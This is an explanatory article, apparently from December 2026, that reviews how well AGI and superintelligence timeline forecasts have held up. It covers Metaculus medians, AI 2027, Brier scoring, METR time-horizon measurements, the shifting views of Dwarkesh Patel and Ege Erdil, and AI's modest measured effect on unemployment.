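Metaculus is a website where volunteers make scored predictions about events. On 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, its median forecast was 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one. Forecasters with outstanding records were much more doubtful. In a tournament that ended that autumn, they gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed.

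AI researchers have also brought their forecasts forward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds that expert forecasts shifted over five years from mid-century towards the near term. In one series of surveys, the median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The later survey had 2,778 respondents, according to Dilmegani, who collects AGI forecasts for the research firm AIMultiple.

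| Who and when | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2022 | Weak form of AGI | 2028 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | Stronger form of AGI | 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| LessWrong users, 2023 | AGI | 2030 |
| LessWrong users, 2023 | Singularity | 2040 |
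| Metaculus, start of 2025 | Stronger form of AGI | July 2031 |
| Effective Altruism Forum users, 2025 | AI does the intellectual work of human experts | 2035 |
| Effective Altruism Forum users, 2025 | Singularity | 2038.5 |
| Metaculus, end of 2025 | Stronger form of AGI | November 2033 |
| LEAP, a panel of 205 experts, spring 2026 | Half the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 |

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum expected the singularity three and a half years after AGI, while Kurzweil predicted a gap of sixteen years. A group can therefore expect AGI later than Kurzweil does but the singularity sooner. Only about 15% of those users expected AGI by 2030, so Kurzweil's date of 2029, which is standard on technology forums, was early even among people who think a lot about AI.

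The LEAP question was about agreement among experts, which may explain why its date looks like an outlier. Experts already disagree about current machines, and half of a panel might still refuse to call a machine AGI years after it could do nearly everything.

These groups' forecasts moved in both directions. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity focused on risks from AI, many people came to expect AGI very soon once OpenAI released its first reasoning models. They became more sceptical during 2025, and the forecast date on Metaculus slipped by more than two years. One reason was a suspicion that much of the recent progress came from letting models think for longer, which companies can't keep doing indefinitely because the cost rises each time.

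In early 2026 opinion turned again, and many experts suddenly thought an intelligence explosion was imminent. The programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, but two months later he called them "alien tools" that were shaking his profession (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). The experts were hardly steadier than r/singularity's members, who are often teased for swinging between despair and triumph. 80,000 Hours thought the technology had improved more evenly, becoming a little more useful every month for years.

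### David Shapiro and *AI 2027*

David Shapiro, a YouTuber with a following among AI enthusiasts, made one of the best-known early forecasts. In spring 2023 he predicted AGI within 18 months, or by about September 2024. OpenAI released its preview of o1 that month. It was an important advance, but few people called it AGI.

In 2025 Shapiro wrote, "The curve is steepening. ASI by 2026 or 2027 confirmed." His AGI forecast had been wrong, and he was now predicting superintelligence, which is harder to achieve. A steeper curve is a reason to expect superintelligence sooner, but it can't confirm an event that hasn't happened. His forecast runs to the end of 2027.

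*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is a more careful forecast that people often misquote. Its title refers to the year of the story's crucial events, but the forecasters' rough median for their first big milestone, a "superhuman coder", was 2028. This meant an AI that could do any programming task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. Later in 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, published a version of their model using his own median settings. It put an automated coder in May 2031, a superhuman AI researcher in March 2032 and ASI in July 2034.

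A detailed scenario is also much less likely than any single part of it. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance. *AI 2027* could therefore be right about most things and still be wrong somewhere, so it makes more sense to check its milestones one at a time. Few of the important ones are due yet. *AI 2027* claims that by July 2027 AI will let people make a game of 2025 quality in a month, and one sceptic has already predicted that this will prove false.

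### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the usual way to grade a forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose one member gave a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2025 and another gave 10%. If AGI did not arrive by then, the first scores 0.9 squared, or 0.81, and the second scores 0.1 squared, or 0.01. A member who said 50% scores 0.25 either way.

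Squaring the error penalizes exaggeration. A member who believes something has a 70% chance of happening can expect an average score of 0.21 if they say 70%, but a worse 0.30 if they say 100% to sound impressive. Reddit's voting doesn't penalize exaggeration in this way.

The result also depends on which years are scored. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028, and an enthusiast had given a 90% chance that it would exist by the end of each year from 2025 on, while a sceptic had given 10%. From 2025 to 2027 the sceptic does better, scoring 0.01 a year to the enthusiast's 0.81. From 2028 to 2030 the scores are reversed. They tie over the six years, although the enthusiast was only three years out and the sceptic might have been expecting AGI in 2080. The sceptic would therefore look like the better forecaster in 2027, but the enthusiast would by 2035.

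Most forecasts on the internet can't be scored like this at all because they come without a probability or a definition.

### The forecasts for 2025

Every year the LessWrong writer jessicata collects predictions about AI and checks those whose dates have passed. *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates eleven forecasts about that year. One was right, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's prediction that no AI system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks, such as writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Another was partly right, and eight overestimated AI, though one of those eight was close.

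The remaining forecast was jessicata's own, and it was too low. In 2023 she had set the puzzle of writing twenty words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. She thought that even if models learned to solve it, they would probably still fail at a similar task that people find easy. By January 2026 a reader had found that two leading models solved the puzzle on the first attempt.

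She warned that the list has a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about next year tend to be those who expect a striking year. The eight failures are therefore good evidence that bold short-term forecasts tend to be too bold, but poor evidence of what most people who follow AI expected. The same caution would apply to r/singularity's own prediction threads.

Some of the failures look different a year later.

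| Forecast | At the deadline | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will write 90% of code by September 2025 | False "in the relevant sense" | Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September |
| 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025 | None solved | OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September |
| 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025 | Best score 37.2% | 74.2% in November |

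Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the first forecast, and readers argued about whether he meant lines of code or useful work. The later figure comes from a securities filing by Anthropic, which Infobae reported in October 2026, so it doesn't show that AI writes 90% of everybody's code. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. Anthropic announced the 74.2% score when it introduced Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools during the test.

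All three forecasts were about a year early. The second has a Brier score of 0.36, and would have the same score if nobody had ever solved a Millennium problem. But these examples are in the table because they nearly came true, and others on jessicata's list did not. In 2025, a Twitter user predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement, and nothing like that has happened.

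Elon Musk replaced a missed forecast with a later one. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, which jessicata marked mostly false. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and would come in 2026 "for sure". Another forecaster on the list said there was "zero chance" that AI able to do all jobs would not arrive by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left in the year, both 2026 forecasts are on course to receive the worst possible Brier score.

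### Forecasts that gave numbers

Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, is unusual because she recorded numerical forecasts and then published her mistakes. In December 2024 she predicted how models would score on a set of tests a year later, and she was too optimistic about nearly all of them. The exception was the mathematics test FrontierMath. The best score on it jumped from about 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3, a week after she registered her forecast.

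She expected the annual revenue rate of the leading AI companies to rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion. Part of the error may come from a starting figure that was too low. Still, although she knew the field well, she overestimated the test scores and underestimated how much people would pay for the models, the reverse of what sceptics usually warn about.

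For 2026, Cotra expected the best model to reach a time horizon of 24 hours, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. She did worse on mathematics. She was about 80% confident that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP are enough on their own to make that forecast wrong, and it scores 0.64. She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost completely automated by the end of the year, and a 5% chance of a system better than the top human expert in every field.

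Forecasts about business and adoption have had mixed results too. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, graded ten of its own predictions from 2025 and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses. One of the misses was a prediction that a big retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents. The report's open forecasts include "AGI 2027".

At New Year, members also had a forecast from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman to argue over. He predicted that the main developments of 2026 would be AI agents in companies and faster scientific research, and he mentioned materials, biology and more efficient computing. Research did speed up, but the most impressive results came in mathematics.

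### Whether AGI had arrived by December 2026

Three definitions used by forecasters give different verdicts on a forecast of "AGI by 2026".

The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant, such as Lean, as well as he could. He was wrong about the date, but AGI exists by his definition, because a system that can help produce a checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is well past that standard.

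*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work, across many fields, at least as well as people. It is harder to judge whether models meet this definition. They now do a great deal of programming, mathematics and writing at that level. But much valuable work is physical, and much of the rest has vague goals, requires other people's cooperation, and produces results that nobody can judge immediately. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and reports that models still struggle with this sort of work. On that evidence, models in December 2026 probably don't meet the definition, though a reader who counts only work done at a computer might disagree.

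Kurzweil's definition is stricter. In a 2024 email quoted in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (Marcus, 2024), he described AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task an educated person can, and kept his date of 2029. He thought that matching the best poets would be harder and might take longer. Failing at one ordinary task is enough to fall short of this definition, and the models fail at running a shop.

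A member who gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 would therefore score 0.01 by Taelin's definition and 0.81 by Kurzweil's.

At New Year 2026, a member posted Karpathy's 2023 remark that AGI would transform society and that people would still be asking whether it was "really reasoning".

### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that does not use the term AGI. It rates a model by the length of the tasks it can finish. The researchers, from METR, first timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, most of them in software. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and calculated how quickly each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

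For example, a model might succeed on 90% of tasks that take a person ten minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 15% of those that take a day. Its time horizon would be an hour. That hour is how long the task takes a person, and the model itself may work for only a few minutes.

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

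Until early 2025 the horizon had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whose forecast jessicata records, expected it to double every 170 days, which would have given about twelve hours. The comparison is rough because the set of tasks changed, but even Greenblatt, who expected progress to speed up, forecast too low a horizon.

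*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once the training method behind reasoning models used a large share of the available computing power. In November METR still estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not yet begun.

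This made some forecasts from 2025 look accurate. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, had predicted that models would be able to work alone for an eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. Wiblin said in early July that models were completing software tasks that take a professional a full day.

People easily read too much into the numbers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share the chart online often imply, or say outright, that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do three days of anybody's job, because the tasks are mostly software, they come with clear instructions, and the comparison is with a skilled person new to the project. An employee who already knows the code would often be faster.

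The 50% success rate matters less when answers can be checked quickly. If a program can detect a failed attempt at once, someone can run the model again, and at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 75% of the time. Without a quick check, half the answers are wrong and users can't readily tell which ones.

Cost is another complication. In episode 47 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), the METR researcher David Rein discussed whether horizons are rising because people spend more on running the models. If so, a model might be able to do a task that is still cheaper to give to a person. That would slow the effect on jobs, though the improvement in ability would be real.

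Extrapolating growth can also give absurd results. Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue would equal the output of the world economy in 2028 if it kept growing at its recent rate. Members of r/singularity had made the same joke that spring, and their 21-month projection would have ended at about the same time.

### Dwarkesh Patel and Ege Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many leading people in AI, used to be cautious about dates. In an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In 2025, his median estimate for when AI could do his small business's taxes, including chasing missing receipts and emailing people for invoices, was 2028.

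On 13 November 2026 he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

His argument depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. Some of it does, because a researcher can train a small model, measure the result and try again within hours. A new idea for a very large model is harder to test, since one experiment can occupy thousands of chips for months. Even models that are very good at the small experiments would have to wait for the large ones, unless they learned to predict their results.

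Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, still expects a longer wait. In a debate with other researchers that Patel published on 27 November, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance, which is high for someone on the sceptical side, of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert.

Erdil appeared on Patel's podcast in 2025 with his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, in an episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. If the title summarized his view fairly, his date is now about fifteen years earlier. He and Patel still disagree, but both now expect AI to do much more, and much sooner, than they did a year and a half ago.

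*AGI is Still 30 Years Away* compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. Very clever AI systems would likewise be one part of a larger transformation, and the other parts could take much longer. The comparison is a good argument against expecting a new economy within a year of AGI. It is less persuasive about the very long run, because sufficiently capable machines could do some of the reorganising themselves.

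### Jobs and unemployment

Members who thought in 2022 that AI would improve enormously within a few years were right about the direction. The boldest forecast dates were too early, sometimes by only a year. Forecasts of how these improvements would affect society have been the least accurate.

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, HRD America reported. If white-collar workers made up even half of the workforce and AI had replaced half of them, unemployment would have risen by about 25 percentage points unless they found other work. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with some 170 million workers. The bank also estimated that building data centres had pushed construction employment 319,000 above its trend.

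The count of layoffs could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better than admitting to poor sales. Another may quietly stop replacing people who leave, which makes it harder for graduates to find work but doesn't add to the count. HRD America also reported that hiring had stalled and that employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls than the month before. One weak month could have many causes, but the unemployment rate would be slow to show this sort of change.

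Some forecasters had distinguished between what AI would be able to do and how much it would change the economy. In 2025 Matthew Barnett expected *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until about 2029, but he did not expect the share of Americans in the labour force to fall by half by then, or the economy to grow by more than 15% in any year. Guive Assadi gave less than a 30% chance that American unemployment would stay above 10% for any six months in the following five years. Neither forecast period has ended, but both forecasts look sensible so far.

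A Twitter user on jessicata's list made a similar distinction about mathematics, predicting in 2025 that AI would dominate human mathematicians within five years but that this would do almost nothing for technology, because most modern pure mathematics has no practical use. The first part is well on its way to coming true, with four years left. The second part would disappoint many members of r/singularity, who hoped that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would soon be able to cure aging.
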